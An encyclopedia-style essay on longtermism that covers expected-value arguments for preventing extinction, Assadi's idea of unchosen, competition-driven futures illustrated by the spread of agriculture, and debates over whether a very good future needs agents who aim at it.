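# Longtermism and unchosen futures: whether the value of the far future depends on what agents intend or on evolution and markets

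## Longtermism and the question of what the future will be like

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral consideration, or the main one, in many of today's most important choices. Its defenders use "the far future" to mean roughly everything more than a century from now, and they often have millions or billions of years in mind. Their best-known practical conclusion is that humanity should spend much more than it does on avoiding extinction. The strength of that conclusion depends on how good the future would be if humanity survived, and longtermists disagree about this. Many expect a very good future only if somebody aims for one. Others suspect that competition will determine how good the future is, whatever anyone aims for.

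### Counting future lives

The case for longtermism starts with a count. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has over 200,000 years to go, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion, as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, point out. Suppose that civilisation stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century. That makes 10¹⁴ future lives, or a hundred trillion. If it spreads across the Milky Way, the figure they use is 10³⁶, and if the inhabitants are digital minds, which could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently than bodies do, it is 10⁴⁵. (They count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not.)

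Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper has the simplest version of this calculation for the future. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the full billion years, at ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is at least a hundred trillion.

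When possible futures differ this much in size, the largest one that cannot be ruled out accounts for nearly all of the expected number of future lives. Someone who comes to think it 50% likely that there will be no future people only has to halve the estimate. But someone who starts from ten billion lives a century for a million years, and then grants a 1% chance of a trillion a century for a hundred million years, has to multiply it by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives. They recognise that this reliance on large scenarios might worry people, so they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives to avoid depending on small chances of settling the galaxy.

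### From the count to preventing extinction

A huge future gives people a reason to act only if they can affect it, and the effects of many actions probably fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions in which the world would stay for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, since an extinct species does not come back. A civilisation that survives its dangers may also last a very long time. So anything that shifts the odds between extinction and survival now will still matter in a million years.

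By this multiplication, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives if 10¹⁴ are to come, and 10¹⁶ lives if 10²⁴ are. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with giving out bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $100 spent on pandemic preparedness saves 200 million lives on their main estimate of the future population, 200 on their low estimate and 0.02 on their lowest. Further asteroid detection saves 300,000, 0.3 and 0.00003 lives on the same three estimates. On the lowest estimate, bednets therefore save more lives per dollar than either, and only work on the dangers of artificial superintelligence saves more than bednets, at 100 lives per $100. That last figure is also the least certain. It assumes that a billion dollars would prevent catastrophe in 1% of the cases where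 it would otherwise happen, and they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this.

Critics have challenged most of these steps. Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, accepts the numbers but disputes the assumption that people should care as much about someone a million years away as about a contemporary. He argues that caring equally about people whose lives nobody can picture would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful. He does not think that distance in time matters in itself, although even a tiny discount would defeat the argument. At 0.01% a year, present interests would weigh more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, accept the standard argument for the sake of discussion but think it proves less than some longtermists want. On their reading,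 it shows that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put significantly more into reducing risks from technology, but not that the far future should govern nearly every decision anyone makes.

Preventing extinction adds value only if the lives it makes possible are worth living, and Greaves and MacAskill assume that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. Greaves and Tarsney also assume that extinction would be very bad, and cite the philosopher David Benatar, among others, for the contrary view. The assumption about welfare may look safe for people now alive, but it is a forecast when applied to the 10²⁴ people who might live in the future.

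### Existential risk and trajectory change

Longtermists usually talk about existential risk, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers the risk of extinction or of any other permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists some existential catastrophes that people could survive: a permanent global tyranny, an artificial intelligence that takes over but conserves some humans as humans conserve giant pandas, and evolutionary processes that wear away everything of value. The end of *Homo sapiens* does not have to be an existential catastrophe either. If successors of some other kind lived equally valuable lives, the future might lose very little value.

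Philosophers have not agreed on what kind of loss makes something an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the loss by expected value or by potential. The two definitions can give different results. If competition was always going to make the world mediocre, for example, the world will fall far short of its potential when that happens, but it will be no worse than a well-informed observer expected the day before.

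A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that civilisation survives. The change can be enormous. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who conquers the world and hands it on to a superintelligent machine with the leader's goals, which could then rule for as long as civilisation lasts. Such a world might be very populous, so the loss of value would come from the quality of people's lives. A trajectory change can also be slight. If several groups settle space and each keeps what it takes, a somewhat larger share for the group with the best values would make the whole future somewhat better, though missing out on that improvement would not be a catastrophe.

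The ruler's machine would be both a trajectory change and an existential catastrophe. Some writers define "trajectory change" so that the two don't overlap. The forum post *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* uses the term only for improvements that come about other than by preventing existential catastrophe. The wider sense is more useful for working out the value of survival, because it separates extinction from everything that could happen to a surviving civilisation.

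### What survival is worth

Let *p* be the probability that civilisation survives and *v* the expected value of the future if it does, and count extinction as zero. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *v*, and a measure that does nothing except make survival likelier has a simple value:

value of lowering extinction risk = (change in *p*) × *v*

Discussions of extinction tend to focus on the first factor, the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it. But the second factor, how good the future would be, can make the product very small or even negative. For example, a programme might raise the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. A great future might score 100, a mediocre one 10, and a bad one, with more misery than happiness, −20.

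| What happens if humanity survives | *v* | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 50% great, 50% mediocre | 55 | +0.55 |
| 10% great, 90% mediocre | 19 | +0.19 |
| 10% great, 90% bad | −8 | −0.08 |

The programme is as effective in the last row as in the first, but it is now harmful, even though one surviving future in ten is still great.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) argue at length that the real *v* is above zero. The sign depends on ethics as well as on forecasting. Some people think that there is a limit to how good a world can be, and that a world of a hundred billion very happy people would come close to it, but that there is no limit to how bad a world can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if someone turned all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach over to producing misery, the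 result would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy world is good. On this view, even a minuscule chance of that would make *v* negative, which is a problem for anyone who holds the view and also wants to put survival first.

The relevant *v* may also be lower than the average over all surviving futures. Work to prevent extinction makes a difference only in worlds where extinction would otherwise have happened. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), following Philip Trammell, expects such worlds to be less coordinated and more poorly directed than others. If so, the futures this work adds are disproportionately those in which competition is least constrained.

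Many measures change both factors at once. If a measure moves *p* from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and *v* from *v*₀ to *v*₁, its value is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v*₀ + *p*₁ × (*v*₁ − *v*₀)

The first term is the gain from being more likely to survive, and the second is the gain or loss from surviving into a different future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which the two have opposite signs. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If there is no other danger, the first term is a gain of 1% of *v*₀ and the second is a loss of 5%, for a net loss of 4%.

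In that paper, *p* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, not just extinction. The algebra is the same, but *v* excludes ruined futures, such as tyrannies and worlds whose value has eroded, which it would have to include if *p* were only the probability of avoiding extinction.

### What makes the second factor large or small

One could ignore all this if *v* were more or less fixed. Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, makes most sense if likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. He suggests they may be, because many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this, partly because groups with different values may divide up the future, in which case its value could be almost any fraction of the best possible.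 Even if a civilisation does drift, something must push it towards good outcomes or away from them.

One answer is that the value of the future depends on what its agents aim at. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future with sailing to an uninhabited island. A ship may reach a large, close island without much skill, but they think this island is small, so somebody has to want to go there and navigate. On this view, *v* is high to the extent that those who hold power, whether humans or their successors, work out what is good and care enough to bring it about, or at least strike bargains with others who do.

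The other answer is selection, the process by which whatever survives, grows or is copied faster becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it to. *The Choice Transition* remarks that the world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is hardly what people in the 1870s were hoping for for their great-great-grandchildren. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks the far future could turn out in a similar way. Those who decline to do what competition rewards would lose ground to those who do it, until the world became one that almost nobody would have chosen. That world might still be decent. Assadi notes that evolutionary processes largely made the present world, which has many good things in it. But something can spread well without being good, so on this answer *v* depends on how often the two go together.

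## Chosen and unchosen futures

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future differs significantly and persistently from the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they could have decided the world's course before the competition took hold. A plainer name is "unchosen future". A chosen future is one within the range that the dominant actors would have picked or reached by bargaining.

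### What counts as chosen

The definition allows an evolutionary future to be good and a chosen future to be dreadful. A chosen future also doesn't have to be one that most people chose, because the definition refers to dominant actors. If a handful of governments agreed on a plan for the world over everyone else's objections and carried it out, the result would be a chosen future.

Compromises count as chosen too. Suppose one bloc of countries wants to leave the Moon untouched and another wants to mine all of it, and they agree to mine half. Neither gets what it wanted, but the outcome lies within what Assadi calls their "bargaining range".

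A chosen future can also contain plenty of competition. Businesses may compete for customers and politicians for votes because somebody set up markets and elections for a purpose. Assadi is concerned with competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" only for futures in which humanity avoids near-term extinction and uncontrolled competition continues. The term therefore excludes a nuclear war that killed everyone, even if a collective action problem led to it. Many extinction risks arise from such problems, in which each actor gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. For example, countries keep nuclear weapons partly because none of them wants to disarm alone.

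The definition is less clear about luck. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that competition might happen to produce a world that people would have chosen anyway. He says he mainly cares about whether anyone really could have chosen, which suggests that such a world is unchosen. But it doesn't meet his paper's definition of an unchosen future, because it is no different from what the dominant actors would have picked. The paper's definition is more useful for judging the future's value, since a world that nearly everyone would have wanted gives people little to worry about, however it came about.

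Choosing the future also requires knowledge. Even perfectly coordinated actors would need to know the effects of their decisions over thousands or millions of years, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could know this.

### A world full of planners

In the interview, Assadi sorts the usual fears about the future into three kinds. Humanity may die out, leaving nobody to make the future good. A powerful human civilisation may pursue bad goals, either under a dictator or because its citizens voted for them. Or powerful non-human agents, such as AI systems, may take over and pursue their own goals. An evolutionary future is a fourth possibility, which is easy to miss if one confuses whether the future contains powerful agents with whether any of them intended how it turned out.

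| Future | Does it contain powerful agents? | Did any of them intend how it turned out? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in a pandemic | No | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | Yes | Yes, the rulers |
| Takeover by AI systems | Yes | Yes, the AI systems |
| Evolutionary future | Yes | No |

Capable people usually get something like what they aim at, but they can fail to, as in the last row, when each of them bears only a small part of the harm they cause. Suppose a hundred herders share a field, and each takes 1% of the grass it can supply. A herder who doubles her take gets twice as much grass, while the field loses only another 1%, and the others bear nearly all of that loss. Every herder can work this out, so they all double their take and the grass soon runs out, even though they may be excellent planners who saw it coming. None of them could have saved the field by holding back alone, and being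 cleverer would have helped only if it had let them make and enforce an agreement. A civilisation of digital minds, or of settlers racing each other through space, could be in the same position on a far larger scale.

Assadi thinks it a reasonable bet that the people in an evolutionary future will be content with it, since many things work better when those involved want them to be that way. He therefore judges a future by whether anyone would have chosen it beforehand, not by whether its eventual inhabitants approve of it.

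### The rise of agriculture

Assadi's main historical example is how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farming yields more food from the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world, so they could not have decided together to do anything else.

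Farming produced more food per hectare than foraging, but not more per hour of work. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared the calories people get from an hour of foraging with those from an hour of growing cereals by hand. Foraging yielded about 50% more, according to a Santa Fe Institute press release (2011). Bowles suggests that early farming succeeded because of its social, military and demographic advantages. The demographic advantage could be very large. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, based on a study of 200 cemeteries, that the average number of children per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10.

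In much of Europe, farmers mostly replaced foragers instead of converting them. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulates the spread of farming and compares the results with the DNA of 618 early Europeans and the known speed of the farming frontier, about a kilometre a year. The simulations matched this evidence only when the two groups rarely had children together and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year.

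Farmers took centuries to replace foragers. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three regions. In eastern Iberia, farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years, and the foragers were gone after about 340. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the figures were about 420 and 520 years. In Denmark, farmers needed about 460 years to become the majority, and in more than half of the simulations that fitted the data, a noticeable forager population remained at the end of the study period. The researchers fitted the model using only cases in which farmers survive in the long run, so the results can indicate how long replacement took but not whether it was inevitable.

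Assadi's claim that few people would have chosen this rests on evidence that early farmers were worse off. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* summarises the usual explanation, that they ran a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients and caught more infections in their settled villages. Researchers often use adult height to measure early health, because hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them. But the sample included only 23 of those foragers, and when the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).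 Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, also report that growth was impaired among early farmers in central and southeastern Europe and took about 6,000 years to recover.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, studied 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some regions, people had started getting shorter before they farmed. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops themselves and kept foraging for a long time, body size stayed fairly stable.

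There are other signs that life got worse. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* concludes that violence was more frequent among farmers than in earlier periods. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* describes a population boom followed by collapses across the continent.

In a 1987 article quoted on the podcast Good on Paper, Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" and wrote that people had to choose between limiting their population and growing more food, and "chose the latter". Assadi replies that agriculture was not really a mistake, since no one chose this path for humanity.

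Some people did choose to farm, however. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga (2024) argues that at least seven populations invented agriculture independently after the seasons became more extreme. Foragers settled down to store food for the lean months, and settled life made farming easier to invent. LaPolice and colleagues also note that foragers in Anatolia took up farming themselves before it spread into Europe. This is compatible with what Assadi says, because a band that decides to store grain for the winter is not deciding that farms should cover the Earth.

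His other claim, that almost no one would have chosen the result, is shakier. The evidence on health is uneven, and Assadi himself notes that no one from the period left a written account of not wanting to become a farmer. Whether foragers would have chosen agriculture also depends on how much of the future they knew about. They might well have refused it if they knew only about the next few thousand years, but they might have accepted it if they also knew about antibiotics. So the example is good evidence that competition can transform the world without anyone deciding that it should, but weaker evidence that people would have decided otherwise.

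### Hard cases

A regulated market is part of a chosen future as long as the regulators are free to set the rules. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks that nuclear power is generally safer and that looser rules would make these countries more competitive. They can keep their rules despite the lost competitiveness. If competition were so fierce that any country with less competitive rules soon fell behind, all countries would end up with whatever rules kept them competitive, and their regulators would no longer be free to choose.

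An arms race results from each government's choice of weapons, even though no government chooses the race itself. If the race never ends, and every country has to organise itself around its army because its neighbours would otherwise conquer it, the future is plainly evolutionary. The case is less clear if one country wins and then rules the world according to the aims it started with. That seems closer to a chosen future, because at least one dominant actor would have chosen it. But if the country had to change to win, say by giving up elections and never restoring them, then competition has shaped the outcome.

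A dictatorship whose values drift can lead to a future that is neither chosen nor, in Assadi's sense, evolutionary. Suppose a world ruler leaves detailed instructions, but ten successors later the government no longer resembles what they describe. If a long series of small misunderstandings caused the change, nobody chose the outcome and competition didn't produce it. The future would be evolutionary if each successor had to win a power struggle and the most ruthless candidate usually won.

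The hardest case is a choice made by agents whose values competition has already changed. Suppose centuries of competition produce people who care only about work, and they then form a world government and vote for a future devoted to work. They have chosen their future, but Assadi would still count it as evolutionary because the dominant actors at the start would not have chosen it.

But competition has also shaped the values of everyone alive today, so a future that today's governments planned in every detail might look evolutionary to a forager of 12,000 years ago. Since there was never a time before competition, anyone who uses the definition has to pick a starting date. The present is the obvious choice, because people alive now are deciding what to do about the future. But then calling a future unchosen means only that today's dominant actors would not have picked it. Whether that is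 a loss depends on whether their values are better than the ones that would replace them.

Values can also change for reasons that people today would welcome. If the dominant actors would happily leave the decision to descendants who had thought about it for longer, whatever those descendants decided would be a chosen future, even if nobody today could describe it.

### The charge of neglect

Assadi argues that writers on the future have paid too little attention to unchosen futures. They tend to discuss the values that will guide society, as in Iain Banks's utopian Culture novels or Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. When they do consider that humanity might not choose its future, many think only of extinction or, more recently, of an AI takeover. One of his examples is Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which deals mainly with extinction and only briefly with what Ord calls "undesired dystopias".

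Assadi lists earlier writers who raised the possibility, starting with the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is about the strategies that would win out among competing space settlers. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of digital minds made by scanning human brains. Bostrom wrote about the subject in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and again in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he worries that competing digital minds might lose the ability to have conscious experiences. The list also includes Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a 2020 research agenda on AI and existential safety by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and a 2020 essay on AI governance by Allan Dafoe, who coined the term "value erosion" for the loss that an evolutionary future might bring. The list may not be complete, but it names only six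 authors in just over twenty years, so when Assadi published his paper in 2023 it was fair to say that the subject had received little attention compared with extinction.

The charge that longtermists treat extinction and AI takeover as the only alternatives to a good future no longer holds as a general claim. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one if we do survive. He concludes that improving the futures in which humanity survives is a larger and more neglected problem than survival itself, though probably less tractable. *Beyond Existential Risk* also counts evolutionary processes as a danger in their own right.

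It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that longtermists write at length about disappointing futures but treat competition as one of many things that might go wrong, without asking whether it will decide the outcome whatever people want. PhilArchive lists no citations of Assadi's paper, but this is weak evidence because such records miss many citations. Longtermists now give much more attention to how good the future would be if humanity survives, but it is less clear that they give much more attention to whether selection might determine this.

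## The argument that a very good future needs agents who aim at it

Longtermists who expect intentions to matter more than competition usually rely, openly or not, on an argument with three premises:

1. Mostly-great futures, which achieve most of the value that could have been achieved, are a narrow target.
2. A process that does not aim at a narrow target is unlikely to hit it.
3. Enough agents will aim at a mostly-great future, and they will have the means to reach it.

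Together, the first two premises imply that humanity will probably miss a mostly-great future unless somebody aims at one. Adding the third gives a reason for optimism. MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to accepting the first two and rejecting the third in two essays for the research group Forethought, *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think that a very good future almost certainly needs people who aim at it, but they are much less sure that there will be enough of them.

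Few longtermists argue at this length that good futures depend on good intentions. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts by assuming that good futures require agents with good values to have at least some power, and calls this assumption "oft made, oft unquestioned". He later questions it himself, suggesting, for example, that any sufficiently sophisticated mind might be conscious, whatever its goals.

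### Christiano's two stories

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He noticed that people give two different explanations of how the future could turn out well. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other until they have made a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. People who believe the first explanation will want effective governments and efficient markets, while those who believe the second will care more about what future people value and about giving altruists more influence.

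Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. One reason is that self-interested people may make a pleasant world for themselves but have little reason to create as many happy people as they could. The other is that most resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and self-interest would not lead such minds to change themselves.

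This is a strong claim, because altruists with 1% of the resources can produce more value than everyone else only if they get more than 99 times as much value from each unit. Christiano doesn't estimate this ratio, and he calls his thinking about how well each group uses its resources "mostly vague hand-waving". The ratio depends on his ethics, in which twice as many happy people are twice as good. Someone who cares less about the number of happy people has less reason to believe in a ratio of 99, unless the machines and joyless minds take over, in which case almost any ratio is possible.

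Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the future would be mostly great. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that altruists control 1% of resources and use them as well as anyone could. They then produce 1% of the achievable value. If the claim is true, everyone else combined produces less than that, so the total is below 2%, even if altruists produce nearly all of it.

So the optimistic conclusion requires altruists to have a large share of the resources, not just 1%. Christiano expects this to happen because he thinks selection favours people who care about the distant future. He also expects most people's long-term values to be fairly similar after reflection. He guesses that a bargain among these values would produce a future perhaps ten times worse, by his own values, than one guided by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. This is better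 than many people fear, but a future ten times worse than the best is still far from mostly great.

### How narrow the target is

To say how narrow the target is, one has to measure how good different futures are. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count extinction as zero, and they give the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how they could go. A future is worth less than 0.5 if it would be better to have a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction than to have that future for certain. This makes it less obvious that most futures fall short, since many people would be horrified at the idea of risking a wonderful world on a coin flip. (They add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take.)

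Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, and animals suffer very little. This world could still lack most of the achievable value in ways that its inhabitants never notice. If they own digital minds as people now own software, and those minds matter morally, a huge population might be much worse off than it needs to be. If they give digital minds the vote instead, the minds may multiply until they control society, which would be a disaster if there is something especially valuable about human values. The common-sense utopia might also be too small. Even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would use only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies.

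A single flaw could do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. If a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors, its value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. One very low score can also make the value low, even if the other scores are high. The scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. In a somewhat similar way, severe depression can make a person's life much worse even when everything else is going well.

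*No Easy Eutopia* gives an example in which a future's value is the product of five factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. The expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The best 0.1% of futures have a value of at least 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, about 7% of 0.48.

These numbers depend heavily on the factors being independent, which they probably aren't. A society that debates openly and admits its mistakes is likely to do better on most moral questions. If, at the opposite extreme from independence, a single random number determined all five scores, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. About one future in eight would then have a value above 0.5, compared with about one in 1,300 if the factors are independent. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. The model illustrates well how a future could get nearly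 everything right and still lose most of its value, but it can't be used to estimate how common such futures are.

The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to less than zero. In the 2026 forum thread *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant objected that the essays assume a net-positive future by default. If future people modify themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressures select their beliefs, this participant would expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely. Including them would take more than a small change to the model. Letting the factors go below zero, for example, wouldn't work because two negative scores would multiply to a positive number. But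 negative futures matter more for whether survival is worth having than for this argument, since they don't widen the range of futures that count as very good.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have another argument for a narrow target, which doesn't depend on multiplying anything. They call a moral view "fussy" if it rates few futures close to the best, and "easygoing" if it rates many that highly. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. On these views, a mostly-great future would have to use most of the galaxies within reach, and use them in almost exactly the right way, because the best use of a galaxy is probably far better than nearly all others.

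Many views that set a fairly low limit on how good a future can be are still fussy about suffering, though such a limit is the obvious way to make a view more easygoing. Suppose that a happy civilisation around one star gets halfway to the limit, and that bad things count separately, with a similar limit of their own. Now take a civilisation that has spread to 10²² stars and is perfect everywhere except around one of them, where life is as bad as it is good elsewhere. The suffering around that one star cancels about half of the value of all the others.

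Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this. The resulting view is easygoing, but it strangely implies that a million galaxies of misery, plus just enough happy galaxies to balance them, are worth the same as extinction. Adding a single happy solar system would then make this a mostly-great future.

Fussy views also have strange implications. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can seem fanatical. Someone who finds it absurd has a reason to doubt the views on which the fewest futures count as near-best, even without a good alternative to them.

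The essay's definition of a fussy view also already includes most of the second premise, that a process which doesn't aim at the target will probably miss it. The essay counts a view as fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely (below 1%, say) when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Someone who thinks competition tends to produce good things would deny that the target is narrow in this sense. For the argument to persuade such a person, "narrow" has to mean that mostly-great futures are a small share of the possible ones. Whether anything other than intention could lead to them is then a separate question.

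### Hitting a narrow target without aiming

Processes without any aim sometimes hit narrow targets. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes would give an animal working wings, but flight has evolved several times. Adam Smith pointed out that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. Humanity has become vastly richer over the last few centuries, although very few people were trying to bring that about.

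MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss these cases and answer that hitting a narrow target without trying would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explains it. These cases do have explanations. Selection favoured wings because they helped animals to survive and reproduce, and bakers make bread because customers pay for it. A process that doesn't aim at a mostly-great future could therefore still produce one if something similarly rewarded steps towards it.

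Wings are a slightly misleading example, because we know about them only because evolution produced them. Evolution has failed to produce plenty of other features, such as wheels on animals. What makes a future good is more like a feature chosen without first checking what evolution tends to produce.

The baker is a better example, because markets often give people what they want. Self-interest could lead to a mostly-great future if what is good for each person added up to what is good overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this might happen if only wellbeing matters and people who have a truly good experience tend to recognise that it is good. People looking for happiness would then discover the best experiences and go on having them. Even then, the best experiences might be possible only for very different minds, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing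 to be a bat. And if either assumption is false, what serves people's own interests can be very different from what is good overall. Self-interested people might create miserable digital servants because they are useful, and not bother to create happy people who are of no use to them.

Today's food market serves customers very well but looks after animals very badly. A baker has to please customers because they can pay, and can go to another baker if the bread is bad. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, factory farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year, and these animals cannot pay anyone to treat them better. People who do not exist yet, and digital minds whose owners designed them to work, would be in much the same position as the animals.

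The most promising reason to think good things might come about unintentionally is that some of them are useful for almost any goal. Whatever future people want, they will probably have to learn a lot and build complicated things to get it. If knowledge or engineering is good in itself, the future will contain some value whatever anyone aims at. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people produce less of something when they want it only as a means to something else. In their example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible and Bob just wants to be well-read, so Alice will probably end up with far more books.

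This reply doesn't always work. Shipping companies own far more ships than ship enthusiasts do. When something is useful enough, people who don't care about it for its own sake may produce enormous amounts of it, and competition can push them to produce more. Settlers who cared only about spreading through space might do more engineering and learn more physics than a civilisation of contented scholars.

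But shipping companies buy the ships that carry cargo most cheaply, not the ones an enthusiast would choose, and they scrap them when they stop making money. If the target is narrow, the details matter a great deal, and people who choose things for their usefulness have no reason to get those details right. So MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion still stands, although the example of the books is not a good reason to believe it.

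The argument's conclusion is only about mostly-great futures. Its proponents agree that useful goods might make the future very good in absolute terms. So the argument shows at most that a future without good intentions would probably be much worse than the best one available. It doesn't show that such a future would be bad, or even worse than the present.

### Will people converge on the good?

People aim at the good, in the sense used here, if they are motivated to do whatever is in fact best and would change course on learning what that is. Someone who would keep fighting poverty after learning that something else was more important does a lot of good without aiming at the good. If most powerful people aimed at the good and worked out what it was, a mostly-great future would be likely. Even a global dictator who did so might bring one about. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a surprising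 number of people who read their drafts expected the future to go this way, but they don't expect it themselves.

People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these things are useful for many different purposes, and the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them and starts to pursue those purposes. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who start walking from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

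Moral progress is not much more reassuring. Societies stopped some of their worst treatment of people partly because the victims protested, went on strike and built political movements. Chickens cannot do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could help people think more clearly about ethics, but only if people want them to. Politicians generally pick advisers who already agree with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. Most people would still buy it even if they suspected that, after many years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see why their partner should matter more than anyone else and would want to spend the money differently.

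Another hope is that people will become more altruistic as they get richer. Most people want only so much for themselves, so someone with a galaxy to spare might give nearly all of it to good causes. Today's billionaires are not an encouraging example. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires may also have no natural limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

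MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, the truth may well seem strange or even alien to most people. Some might learn it and not care, and others might avoid learning it for fear that they would start to care. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people who start with different values would all end up with the same ones. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are the best. If a very good future is a narrow enough target, each would then think that the other was wasting most of the universe.

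The half of this argument that assumes there are no moral facts is more convincing. The other half depends on guessing what the moral truth is like and how future people would react to it, which nobody is in a good position to do.

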